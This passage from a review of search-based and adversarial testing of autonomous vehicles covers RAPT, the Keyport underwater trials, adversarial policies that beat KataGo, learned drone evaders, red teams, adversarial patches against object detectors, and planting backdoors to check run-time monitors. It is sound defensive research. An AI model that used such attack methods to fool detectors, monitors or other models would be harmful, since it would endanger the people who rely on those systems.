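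Comparing two versions of the software partly shows whether a failure was avoidable, without any rules about blame. If the old version still works under almost the same disturbances that make the new version fail, the failure was probably avoidable.

The other common fault is repetition, because an algorithm that has found one failure can score well by producing slight variations of it. Corso and colleagues ran a search with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a stopped car. They then added a reward for failures in which the vehicles and pedestrians followed different paths from those in earlier failures. Of the next 25 failures, 15 were caused by pedestrians, four involved a car braking too little for a pedestrian, and six involved one car coming too close to the other.

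That is a clear improvement, although the car still could not have prevented most of the failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two remedies to future work. Different paths are also an imperfect sign of different faults. Two drones may crash in different places because of the same line of code, or in the same place because of different faults, so engineers still have to investigate the causes.

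A search that keeps finding the same fault can look far more productive than it is. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested commercial software, still in development, that calculates an aircraft's path between waypoints. Adaptive stress testing produced 4,394 failures in 5,000 runs, compared with five for random simulation. But many of these failures occurred because the search had placed two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from each other. Adaptive stress testing took 61 runs to find its first failure and random simulation took 128, so it was about twice as fast, though this was a single comparison.

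The search found failures that random simulation missed, including some that occurred when two waypoints were close together but not identical. In one of these, the calculated turn ran about 3 nautical miles too far. The developers' usual test method, which used routes from a navigation database, found no failures in 5,000 runs. Either the search had found a gap in that method or it had created routes that no airline would fly. Only someone who knows how pilots enter waypoints could tell which.

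### Which search method is best?

No method does best in every comparison. Moss and colleagues also tried the *cross-entropy method*, which draws a batch of random tests, keeps those closest to failure, and shifts the distribution towards them before drawing the next batch. It found only 24 failures in 5,000 runs. But it did much better in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with deep reinforcement learning in two traffic scenarios. In both, the algorithm drove one car and tried to make the others crash without crashing itself.

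| Scenario | Method | Failures in 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane line of cars | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane line of cars | Deep reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane road | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane road | Deep reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

Deep reinforcement learning found more failures per run than the cross-entropy method on the multi-lane road, a result Chang and colleagues emphasise. But its runs took more than three times as long, so the cross-entropy method found more failures per hour. The cross-entropy method also had an advantage because it adjusted a ready-made template of aggressive driving, whereas the neural network had to learn to steer and accelerate from scratch. On the multi-lane road, the network's crashes scored higher on a measure of severity.

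A template works well when engineers already know roughly what kind of manoeuvre causes trouble, but a method with more freedom is more likely to find something new when they don't. The failures in this study were common, with up to half of all runs ending in a crash, so it gives little evidence about which method would better find a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

Researchers have also begun to guide searches with generative AI. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, can generate whole sequences of gusts or sensor errors instead of choosing them one at a time. However, there are few failures to train it on at the start of a search. A language model can generate situations that testers did not include in the test space. Given a description of the Navy's drone boats, it might generate a scenario in which a boat is towed out of harbour, which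 a search limited to waves and obstacles could never reach. An ordinary search could then look for the timing and the faulty command that make the tow dangerous. To compare these methods fairly with older ones, testers would have to count the distinct faults found per hour of computing, including the time spent training the generative model.

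## What have these searches found in military systems?

Published searches of military systems have mainly found faults in navigation and route planning, usually in research software rather than in vehicles in service. Most of the best-documented searches tested software for airliners or cars. Among the military searches, the fullest account is of RAPT, the test-planning tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL).

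### Why RAPT looks for boundaries

Mullins and colleagues argue that live tests are too scarce to use on missions whose outcome is already certain. RAPT therefore searches for performance boundaries and returns pairs of scenarios that are close together in the test space but end differently.

These pairs help with diagnosis. If a vehicle hits a barrier, any of a dozen conditions might be responsible. If it avoids the barrier in a similar scenario, the cause is probably one of the few important conditions that differ between the two. The pair also marks one limit of the conditions in which the vehicle works, which helps a commander set its operating envelope.

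Earlier searches mostly counted only collisions as failures. RAPT looks for the boundary between any two outcomes, so it can also find the point at which a vehicle turns for home or skips part of its mission. Engineers don't need to write one formula that ranks all these outcomes from good to bad. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, but RAPT ranks its pairs by how close together they are, so someone still has to work out which boundaries matter.

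### How RAPT chooses its runs

An engineer first defines the test space and a *score tree*. The bottom level of the tree contains measurements from the simulation, such as the vehicle's closest distance to each obstacle. Thresholds turn these into passes and fails, which the tree combines into one overall result for safety and one for the mission. To pass on safety, for example, the vehicle must avoid every obstacle and no-go area and reach its recovery point. Each run therefore passes on both, on safety only, on the mission only, or on neither. A boundary can lie between any two of these four outcomes, so there are six possible kinds of boundary.

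RAPT then runs a first batch of scenarios and fits a surrogate model to the results. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version that used Gaussian process regression, which predicts the score at an untested point and how uncertain that prediction is. This method takes too much computation when there are many conditions and many runs. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes a model that needs less computation, based on each point's nearest neighbours. It favours points whose neighbours are far away and have widely varying results.

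The variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), where p is the share of neighbouring runs that passed. With ten neighbours, the variance is zero if all passed, 0.09 if nine passed, and 0.25, the maximum, if five passed. High variance therefore suggests a nearby boundary between passing and failing. The distance term keeps the search from repeatedly running nearly identical scenarios.

Many conditions have little effect, but including them can make a search that relies on distance less effective. When Mullins added as many as ten irrelevant inputs to a mathematical test function, the share of runs that landed near a boundary fell by about 90%. With an improved version of the search, which estimates how much each input matters and scales the distances accordingly, the share fell by only about 15%.

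After the runs, a clustering algorithm groups those that had the same outcome and lie close together in the test space. For each run, RAPT finds the nearest run in a group with a different outcome. If the two are close enough, they become a boundary pair.

This procedure is less suited to very rare failures. Suppose a failure occupies one ten-millionth of the test space and every run around it passes. The variance there is zero until a run lands inside, so the surrogate model contains no sign of the failure. A million evenly spread runs would have only about a 10% chance of hitting it. Finding such a failure therefore depends largely on luck, although RAPT can explore it efficiently after the first hit.

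### The underwater vehicle in simulation

Mullins compared RAPT's search with a Sobol design, a standard way of spreading runs evenly through a test space. On a mathematical function with two inputs and sharp boundaries, the search needed 500 runs to cover 90% of the boundaries, and the Sobol design needed 1,100. With three inputs, the search needed 12,100 runs and the Sobol design 26,200. The search needed less than half as many runs in both cases, but adding one input multiplied the runs about 24-fold for both methods. On a function that mixed sharp boundaries with gentler slopes, the difference was much smaller, at 700 runs against 800.

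The larger comparison used a simulated underwater mission with 18 conditions that varied, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the period in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit. Mullins submitted a million runs for each method. Compared with the Sobol design, RAPT's search put 20% fewer samples on the most common boundary and at least 50% more on each of the others. Its pairs were 4% to 8% closer together.

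Scenarios that are close together on the study's normalised scale can differ a great deal at sea. Mullins calculates that a distance of 0.01 could mean moving a barrier by 152 metres or changing the start time by 27 minutes. With 18 conditions to vary, a million runs still leave large gaps between the scenarios tested.

APL wrote both the vehicle's software and the search tool, and designed the software to make poor decisions so that all four outcomes would occur often enough to study. One fault the search exposed was already well known. The software steered the vehicle as if the destination attracted it and obstacles repelled it, so the vehicle could get stuck where the two effects balanced.

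A more revealing pair of scenarios differed mainly in when the vehicle had to transmit. In the first, it used so much fuel trying to get past a barrier that it could not finish its mission. In the second, a shorter transmission window made it leave the barrier sooner, which saved enough fuel to finish the mission. But it then got trapped between the barriers and a no-go area. As its fuel ran low, an emergency rule let it ignore the no-go area, and it went straight through to reach the recovery point. A tester who looked only at the mission score would have rated the second run higher.

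### Navigation errors and noisy results

The study of 40,000 scenarios was meant to show how random errors affect the results. The route planner ignored errors in the vehicle's estimated position, so even small errors could make the vehicle miss a survey area or cross a no-go area. Plotting the position of the no-go area against the vehicle's closest approach gave a broad band of results, with a wide region in which the vehicle could either succeed or fail.

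These failures were common, but the engineers learned little from them about the vehicle's decisions, because it followed nearly the same route each time. Mullins was more interested in a scenario that ended safely in half the runs and in a collision on the way home in the other half. The mission began near the peak of the tidal current, between 2 and 3 a.m. In some runs the software calculated that the vehicle had enough fuel to continue against the current, and in others the vehicle turned back. Small errors in the estimated position were enough to change the decision.

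A search based only on passes and fails could easily overlook this scenario. Mission success varied less there than in some less interesting parts of the test space, but the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply because some runs turned back long before reaching it.

Mullins and colleagues built mathematical functions that behaved like the vehicle simulation to measure how noise affected the search itself. They gradually widened the zone around each boundary in which the outcome was uncertain. RAPT's search found boundaries better than the Sobol design when this zone was narrow, but its advantage shrank as the zone widened. Once the standard deviation reached 0.35 on the functions' scale, outcomes overlapped throughout the test space, so the search had no pattern to follow and spread its runs in the same way as the Sobol design.

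In another test, Mullins gave every run the same small chance of a wrong result, wherever it lay in the test space. RAPT's search treated these wrong results as signs of a boundary and wasted runs around them. Its performance fell steeply as the error rate rose from zero to 10%, although it remained better than the Sobol design. An intermittent sensor or software fault could have the same effect on a search of a real system.

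Mullins and colleagues dealt with the first kind of noise by grouping runs by continuous scores, such as the closest distance to a waypoint. They worked down the score tree one level at a time, because grouping by every measurement at once would have been slow and left the runs too far apart to form clusters. Mullins reports that this increased the number of scores the tool could handle together from 2 to 66.

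The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides of each boundary apart. Its accuracy fell to chance as navigation drift increased when the boundaries were based on passes and fails, but stayed about the same when they were based on distances to the waypoint and recovery point. Continuous scores like these distances let engineers distinguish unreliable navigation from a change in the vehicle's goal. Either can cause a catastrophe, so testers still need pass-or-fail results to assess safety.

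### The trials at Keyport

In November 2017 the APL team took RAPT's scenarios to the Navy's underwater test range at Keyport, Washington. They used an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 metres long, running APL's software as a stand-in for a system the Navy might test.

The team simplified the mission so that each run took less than 30 minutes. They couldn't put large obstacles in the water, and the Iver2 had no sonar to detect them, so they marked no-go areas on a map and simulated the sonar. A "collision" meant that the vehicle had entered one of these areas.

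To plan its tests, the team had about 120,000 simulated missions that varied 13 conditions. The vehicle completed its mission objectives in 93% of them but broke a safety rule in 57%. The team could do only 24 runs at the range, so it chose five boundary pairs and planned to run each scenario twice, with a few runs in reserve.

Before going to sea, the team simulated another 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario. Several scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the first search had indicated, and some were close to boundaries it had missed. The team prepared altered versions of the two most sensitive pairs in case the originals didn't work.

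The tidal data bore almost no relation to the currents at Keyport, and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulation, though Mullins describes it in one place as faster and in another as slower. The vehicle behaved as if it had more starting battery power and later deadlines.

| Behaviour the pair tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area near the first waypoint | Matched the simulation |
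| Abandoning the second waypoint when a no-go area is too close | Matched, but the rest of the route differed |
| Leaving the survey early to transmit | Appeared as predicted only after the team changed the transmission window |
| Going back to finish the survey after transmitting | Appeared after the team reduced the starting battery level, but the vehicle returned earlier than predicted |
| Transmitting before the survey | Matched, but bad weather allowed only one run of the pair |

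Mullins concludes that the trials confirmed the boundaries and that the team had predicted every behaviour in advance. This conclusion is reasonable for the types of behaviour, but less so for the exact conditions that trigger them, because two of the five pairs needed adjustment on the spot. The extra simulations had also predicted several possible behaviours around some scenarios, which made a match more likely.

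The trials also provide no evidence about some software faults that the search had found. These faults occurred unpredictably, and the team left them out because reproducing them at sea would have taken too long. Mullins calls them important and says they deserve more thorough testing. They may have been closer to the rare failures that worry a navy than anything the team tested.

### Surface vessels

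*Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems* (Stankiewicz, 2022) applied a related search to software that steers an uncrewed surface vessel through traffic. The search varied encounters with other vessels, and a clustering algorithm grouped the failures. Several types of failure surprised Stankiewicz, who had designed the planning software. The method also compares software versions to show where a new one performs worse. Stankiewicz tested the planner on the water in a vessel about 9 metres long, in encounters that included overtaking and two vessels crossing its path.

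Finding failures of this sort depends on a way to score good seamanship, which is harder to define than a collision. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea deliberately leave room for judgement. Johns Hopkins APL has developed a scoring tool for the Navy, which has been used in studies of the uncrewed ships Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk. APL found that experts disagreed about basics such as whether a ship should turn by 25 or 30 degrees. In an early comparison, the tool's scores correlated somewhat with those of Navy instructors, but APL said it was too soon to draw conclusions. The tool does not search for failures itself, but a search guided by a flawed scoring method would concentrate on the wrong manoeuvres.

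### Army ground vehicles

An off-road vehicle has no lanes to follow and has to interpret camera images of bushes, trees and shadows. In *Adversarial Scene Generation for Virtual Validation of Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Sender, Vasudevan and colleagues from the University of Michigan, the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center and Ford searched for scenes that would confuse such a vehicle but not a human driver.

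Their simulated vehicle used a neural network to identify drivable ground in camera images and a route planner to avoid everything else. The team deliberately trained the network on scenes containing barberry bushes but no juniper trees, then tested it on scenes with both. This flawed network mistook shadows for obstacles. A deep reinforcement learning algorithm moved the bushes and trees around a flat landscape to make the vehicle take a long, winding route when a much shorter one existed.

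The score was mainly the square of the ratio of the vehicle's route length to the length of the best possible route. The team added a term for sharp turning and a small one for how visible the obstacles were. A vehicle on an ideal route would score about 1, while one that drove twice as far as necessary would score about 4 or more. The team considered scenes scoring at least 3 worth a developer's attention.

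| Bushes and trees | Speed (metres per second) | Scenes scoring at least 3 | Scenes scoring at least 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 682 | 138 | 8.31 |
| 16 | 5 | 126 | 7 | 6.79 |
| 32 | 5 | 477 | 82 | 6.67 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 305 | 67 | 8.00 |

Each row comes from one search of about 5,000 scenes, which took eight hours on eight simulators. In the hardest scenes, the vehicle usually drove in a loop or went around nearly all the obstacles. The planted flaw was only partly responsible. In one replay, the vehicle turned to avoid a tree's shadow, which left the next point on its route off to one side. It could drive only at a constant speed, so it circled to reach the point. Training the network on juniper trees might have removed the trigger, but the vehicle still couldn't have slowed down.

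The study has no random baseline. Placing eight bushes and trees at random might also have confused a vehicle that avoids shadows, so the counts don't show how much the learning algorithm helped. Sender and colleagues also report that the vehicle often behaved very differently when they ran the same scene again, for reasons they had not identified. Engineers need to reproduce a failure reliably before they can tell whether a change has fixed it.

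Later work at Michigan tested software developed outside the university. *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, 2026) examined the Robotics Technology Kernel, autonomy software for Army ground vehicles. In the simulation, a vehicle running the software had to follow a lead vehicle that drove a set path. The search attacked the follower's satellite navigation by blocking its data, shifting its reported position by a fixed amount, or making the position drift. This work followed an earlier paper written with the Army centre, *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues, 2024).

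The search used a genetic algorithm, which tests a set of attacks, keeps the most useful ones, and combines and alters them to make the next set. An attack counted as more useful if it caused a severe failure or one unlike those already found. The algorithm compared each run with a run on untampered data to distinguish missions that barely succeeded from those that went well.

The follower fell too far behind, ran out of time, left the path, or finished badly. A position error of 1.1 metres and a drift of 0.1 metres per second were together enough to cause a failure. If that drift lasted 30 seconds, the total error would be 4.1 metres, about the width of a road lane. Civilian satellite receivers are often wrong by more than a metre without any attack, so an enemy might only need to add a slow drift that looks like ordinary error.

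Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that the search found many more failure-causing conditions than random tampering did, but their abstract gives no counts to show how large the advantage was. They also say the failures caused by drift resembled behaviour seen in earlier tests with position errors. This resemblance makes the result more credible than a failure known only from one simulator.

### Bugs in real software, and rare battles

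The largest published number of faults comes from a simpler method, which feeds a system abnormal data, such as a sensor reading outside the possible range or a value that makes the software divide by zero, until the system does something unsafe. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* describes ASTAA, a tool from Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center that does this without needing the source code. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018) analyses more than 150 bugs that ASTAA found in real systems, although not necessarily military ones. Bugs like these are easier to recognise than a poor choice of route, because engineers rarely disagree about whether a crash is a fault.

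LANTERN addresses rarity more directly by searching combat simulations for rare outcomes. It found rare, extreme outcomes with about 3% of the computing that random sampling needed. At that ratio, finding an outcome that occurs once in 100,000 simulated battles would take about as much computing as 3,000 random battles. But an extreme result may come from luck or tactics, so the search can find a disaster without showing that any machine was at fault.

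### How strong is the evidence?

These studies support using search to find faults in navigation and planning, but most provide little evidence about very rare failures. More than half the simulated missions before the Keyport trials broke a safety rule, and up to 14% of the scenes in an off-road search met the threshold for a developer's attention. RAPT halved the number of runs needed to map common failures, but this doesn't show that it could find a failure that occurs once in a million missions.

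In most cases, researchers also tested their own work. APL wrote RAPT, the simulation and the underwater vehicle's software, and Sender and colleagues tested software with a flaw they had put there. Testing with a known flaw is a sensible first check, because a search that misses it is unlikely to be good at finding unknown ones. The failures Stankiewicz found are better evidence because they were unexpected, even though Stankiewicz also built the planner. The convoy study and ASTAA are more convincing still in this respect, because the people who built the search had not designed the software to fail.

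Few published accounts follow a fault from discovery through correction to a second test. Mullins suggests that developers could use boundary pairs to improve later versions of the underwater vehicle's software, but the Keyport trials changed the scenarios, not the software. Stankiewicz's comparison of software versions would help to check a repair, since it can show whether the repair has caused another failure.

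RAPT remained at Keyport after the trials, and Mullins expected the Navy to use it to plan more tests of underwater vehicles. If RAPT has since exposed a dangerous fault in an operational vehicle, the Navy would have good reason to keep the fault secret. The public record may therefore understate what these searches have found, but it can't show that the Navy has found or fixed anything more serious.

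## What do red teams and learned opponents add?

RAPT fixed every condition before a mission began. It could put an obstacle in a bad place, but it couldn't move the obstacle in response to the vehicle's turns. An enemy can watch a system, learn how it behaves and act when that behavior leaves it exposed. A search over fixed conditions will miss that kind of failure because no single condition causes it.

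### Learning a patrol's habits

Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, built a simulated intruder to test teams of patrol robots. The intruder gets one attempt to stay at one spot in a building for a set time, such as 90 seconds, without a robot coming past.

The intruder first collects examples by watching the robots without attacking. After 90 seconds, it can work out whether an attack begun at each spot would have succeeded. A small neural network learns from these examples which robot movements come before a long gap. The intruder waits until at least half its time has gone and further delay might mean missing its chance, then attacks as soon as the network predicts success.

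With an hour, this intruder succeeded in 76% of simulations, compared with 52% for one that chose its time and place at random. With only five minutes, the figures were 60% and 53%, so most of the advantage came from having time to watch.

The choice of opponent also changed which patrol looked safest:

| How the robots choose their next stop | Success of an intruder that strikes as soon as a robot leaves | Success of a random intruder | Success of the learned intruder |
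|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding for tasks | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| Predicting which places have gone longest without a visit | 42% | 52% | 66% |
| Learning from experience during the patrol | 25% | 57% | 71% |
| At random | 25% | 60% | 74% |

Random patrols did worst against the learned intruder, although they seem like a good defence against an opponent that studies habits. They sometimes left large areas empty for a long time, and the intruder only had to notice. A tester who used only the simple scripted intruder in the second column would have ranked the patrols in almost exactly the reverse order. Testing with the random intruder gave the correct order but made every patrol look safer than it was.

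Ward and colleagues also ran the intruders on recordings of three real robots patrolling an office. Given 20 minutes to make a 90-second attack, the learned intruder succeeded in 21 of 25 recordings and the random one in 18, which is too small a difference to prove much. The intruder could also see every robot all the time, which gave it a generous advantage. Recorded robots can't respond, so these tests only cover an opponent adapting to a patrol that doesn't adapt to it.

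### Training an opponent against a frozen system

The best-known experiments with learned opponents come from the board game Go. In these experiments, testers freeze the system under test so that it stops learning, then use reinforcement learning to train a second program solely to beat it. Then they study how the second program wins.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could give KataGo's neural network any position and see the output, but not the network's internal values.

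The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing each move without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This was close to a technicality, so the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary.

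The second adversary exposed a worse flaw by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won 97% of games even when KataGo used enough search to be stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million steps of search per move. Yet the adversary lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

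KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and this mistake had almost never hurt it in those games, so its average strength was no guide to its worst-case performance. Ordinary matches against strong players, however many, would also have been a poor way to find the weakness, because strong players had no reason to play in the way that exposed it.

KataGo's developer then began training it on positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others:

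| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | Original adversary never won | Retrained adversary won 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Final version lost a few per cent of games | New adversary won 81%, using under 5% of the defender's computing |
| A different type of neural network | Not trained against known attacks | Ring attack still worked |

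Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Humans found the variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one almost from scratch. In another, quite different attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and lost a winning position. The adversary that used this attack won 91% of its games against a late-2023 version of KataGo.

The gap between the middle and right-hand columns is the useful number for a tester. Rerunning the original attack would have given the first repair a perfect score, so a repaired system needs to be tested against a new opponent trained against the repaired version.

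These results are several years old and concern a board game with perfect information, but the pattern has since appeared in another two-player game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a learned opponent eventually won more than half its games against frozen players from every training method compared, although players trained against a range of opponents were harder to exploit than one that had trained alone.

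### Drones that chase and drones that flee

Recent work on drone interception is closer to military use. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz simulated a drone that tries to catch another in a net within ten seconds. Gavin works at the defence company Thales.

The study compared three pursuers in an arena 40 metres square and 14 metres high. One flew straight at the target, one used an improved version of the guidance rule found in many missiles, and one had learned to chase. The target hovered, followed a scripted rule that steered it away from the pursuer and the walls, or used evasive flying it had learned. The table gives the share of runs in which the target escaped, either by lasting ten seconds or because the pursuer crashed or left the arena.

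| Pursuer | Hovering target | Scripted evasion | Learned evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the target | 0% | 67% | 75% |
| Missile-style guidance | 0% | 1% | 47% |
| Learned | 76% | 50% | 32% |

The middle row makes the strongest case here for using a learned opponent. Tests with the scripted target would have suggested that targets almost never escape missile-style guidance, but the learned target escaped nearly half the time by using sharp turns, dives, and sudden stops followed by a feint.

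Some of that 47% may be due more to the arena than to the drone. In 27% of runs the pursuer crashed or flew out of bounds, partly because its guidance took no account of the walls, which wouldn't exist in open sky. In the other 20% the target outlasted the pursuer, which is harder to attribute to the arena. The designers had also seen that an evader could learn to stay safe by flying close to the walls, where the pursuer tended not to follow, so they penalised it for going there.

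The bottom row shows that the learned pursuer was the best at catching the learned target but missed three-quarters of the targets that did nothing. Gavin and colleagues think it had rarely encountered such targets, since its opponent in training was always trying to escape. It was also given no record of the target's past positions, so it could not tell that a target was staying put.

The two drones trained together, each adapting to the other's changing tactics. If the testers had stopped training the pursuer and trained a new evader against it, that evader would probably have learned to hover, because hovering worked.

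Designers can reduce this kind of forgetting by keeping old opponents. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each side plays half its training runs against the other's latest version and half against frozen earlier versions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar pool in *AgilePE* for drones that chase each other around a small indoor arena. They report that tactics such as baiting emerged without anyone programming them. Testers could likewise run every new software version against all the opponents that beat earlier versions.

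### What a learned opponent shows about a particular system

Two systems can fail equally often but in different ways. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), an adversary controlled the traffic around three simulated driving programs. Two of them crashed at the same rate, 51%, but in different types of collision. The third, which was partly learned, coped well at low speed, but when it crashed the relative speed was 19.7 metres per second (about 71 kilometres an hour). *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) found that an adversary tuned to one driving program learned that program's weaknesses. An opponent trained against an earlier version of a system's software may therefore be a poor test of a later one.

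Testers should also run a random opponent with the same powers before they credit a learned one with finding a weakness. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work in which an attacker took over one member of a cooperating team and the team then failed. When the new study made one team member act at random, the team's failure rate also rose sharply, so much of the damage might have come from losing a teammate rather than from clever play by the attacker.

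Testers also have to decide what the opponent can do. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, point out that an opponent's ability to disrupt must be limited if the failures it causes are to be realistic, and that researchers often pick the limit by hand. Measured probabilities limit wind and sensor noise, but there are none for an enemy drone, so testers have to set its top speed, what it can see, and how much it knows about the system it is attacking. An opponent with too much power produces failures that no enemy could cause, while one with too little makes the system look safer than it is.

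### Human red teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teams to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. The US Army made red teaming more systematic at Fort Leavenworth after intelligence failures in Iraq.

People can attack parts of a system that a simulator leaves out. They can mislead an operator, tamper with a maintenance laptop, or notice that a vehicle always returns by the same route. A red team for an uncrewed vehicle therefore needs skills that include enemy tactics, electronic warfare, computer security and machine learning. The National Academies recommend that a well-resourced red team with up-to-date knowledge of attacks start work as early as developmental testing, partly because military AI often contains open-source software that an enemy may have studied or altered.

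A red team can find weaknesses quickly if it has the trained model and its training data. It will find fewer if it has only what an enemy could observe from outside, but the results give a better idea of how hard a real attack would be. It makes sense to start with full access and then check which attacks still work without it. Keeping the model secret may protect it less than it seems to, because the ring attack on KataGo worked against other Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

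The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires programme managers to make sure that independent testers can get the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers are also to help write contracts that secure the trained models, software emulations and access to the developer's computing environment. The test team must include AI experts and record the problems it discovers and any unexpected behaviour.

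The manual requires live fire tests to cover deception, data poisoning, and attempts to question a system for information or extract information from it. But it sets no procedure for a red team by that name and does not specify who should be on one. It also excludes reinforcement learning, so it would not cover a drone that learned to chase targets as the one above did, even though learned opponents are especially good at exposing weaknesses in such systems.

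Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that teams attacking AI should adopt the formal rules of engagement that cyber red teams use. For a weapon, such rules would specify which components the team may touch, when it must stop, and who receives the findings. The paper notes that engineers often can't patch a flaw in an AI component. A report of such a flaw may therefore stay useful to an enemy for as long as the weapon is in service, which makes the choice of who receives it delicate.

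Failed attacks are probably the most neglected part of a red team's record. Engineers can learn what to fix from a list of successful attacks, but readers also need to know what the team tried, for how long, with what access and against which software version to judge how thoroughly it searched.

### The Navy's pirate boats

The US Navy keeps a fleet of uncrewed boats to play the enemy. *Swarms of Pirates* (Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues, 2022) describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a Navy engineering branch in California gave the boats more autonomy. The Navy wanted realistic swarms because small, fast boats are a proven threat. In 2000, one packed with explosives badly damaged the destroyer USS Cole.

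The boats are 8-metre inflatables with two outboard engines. Steering each one by remote control takes many operators, so the new software lets one person direct a group. The operator chooses the formation, speed and direction, and each boat computes its own path. The boats send each other only their operating mode, position and velocity, between three and ten times a second, so each must predict what the others will do next.

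A swarm at high speed is dangerous to the people running the test, so they set a maximum speed and a minimum distance between boats, and monitor both using live position data. A safety driver normally rides on each boat and can take over at once. The drivers stay ashore in very rough seas, during live fire, and when the boats are too fast or too close together for a human to react in time.

The Navy tested the red team's own software before relying on it. Evaluators added formations, speeds and manoeuvres that were not in the original requirements. In a 2019 competition, the laboratory's software beat a rival, and no hazardous manoeuvres were recorded under autonomous control.

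In this red team, a person supplies the tactics and the boats carry them out. The boats don't learn a defender's habits, though the Navy's eventual aim was a fully autonomous red team. Vander Hook and colleagues report how well the boats kept formation but not what they revealed about the ships they attacked, so we can't tell from their account how many weaknesses such exercises find. The safety rules also protect the defender a little, because a real attacker would ignore the minimum distance and might sacrifice one boat to get another through.

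Boats like these would work well with a learned opponent. If the Navy wanted to test an autonomous patrol vessel, it could train simulated attackers against a frozen copy of the vessel's software, pick the few plans that beat it most reliably, and have an operator try them on the water. The Navy could run far more attacks in simulation than at sea, and the boat trials would then show whether the vessel still made the same mistakes with real radar, spray and radio delays.

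### Attacks on perception

An enemy can also manipulate what a system's sensors detect. The National Academies note that camouflage, concealment and deception can work even when the system's cyber defences hold, because the enemy only has to change the scene in front of the sensor.

Testers can measure how vulnerable a vision component is to attack with digital or physical tests. In a digital test they alter the image file, which gives the attacker control of every pixel and lets a computer run thousands of trials. In a physical test they put a real object in front of a real camera, where distance, angle, lighting and blur all interfere with the attack. A successful digital attack shows that the component has a weakness, but only a physical test can show that an enemy could use it.

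A good test records the share of images that the component gets wrong, and also how long the error lasts, over what distances and angles, and whether the vehicle does anything harmful as a result. The share alone is not enough to predict what the vehicle will do. Suppose an altered object causes errors in 30% of camera frames, and the vehicle acts only after five wrong frames in a row. If the errors were independent, all five frames in any given run would be wrong about 0.24% of the time. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so one error makes the next more likely, and the true figure could be far higher.

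In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme on such attacks called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It produced public tools for testing defences repeatedly under the same conditions. Its public resources included APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors. The photographs were taken in public places at different distances and angles. In the 2020 paper that introduced the collection, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the patterns could still cause the intended false detections, mostly when their designers had full access to the detector, and that software could often flag the patterns as suspicious.

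GARD mostly tested components. Its successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to build a working AI red team and try it on autonomous ground and air vehicles close to being fielded. Vehicle tests are better suited than component tests to showing whether the vehicle does the wrong thing, which is what a commander would ask. The programme's description sets out the planned exercises but gives no results.

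Testers can't try every possible backdoor trigger, so the National Academies suggest planting a simulated backdoor, setting it off, and checking whether the run-time monitor detects it. This tests the monitor without requiring anyone to guess the enemy's trigger.

### When the red team doesn't win

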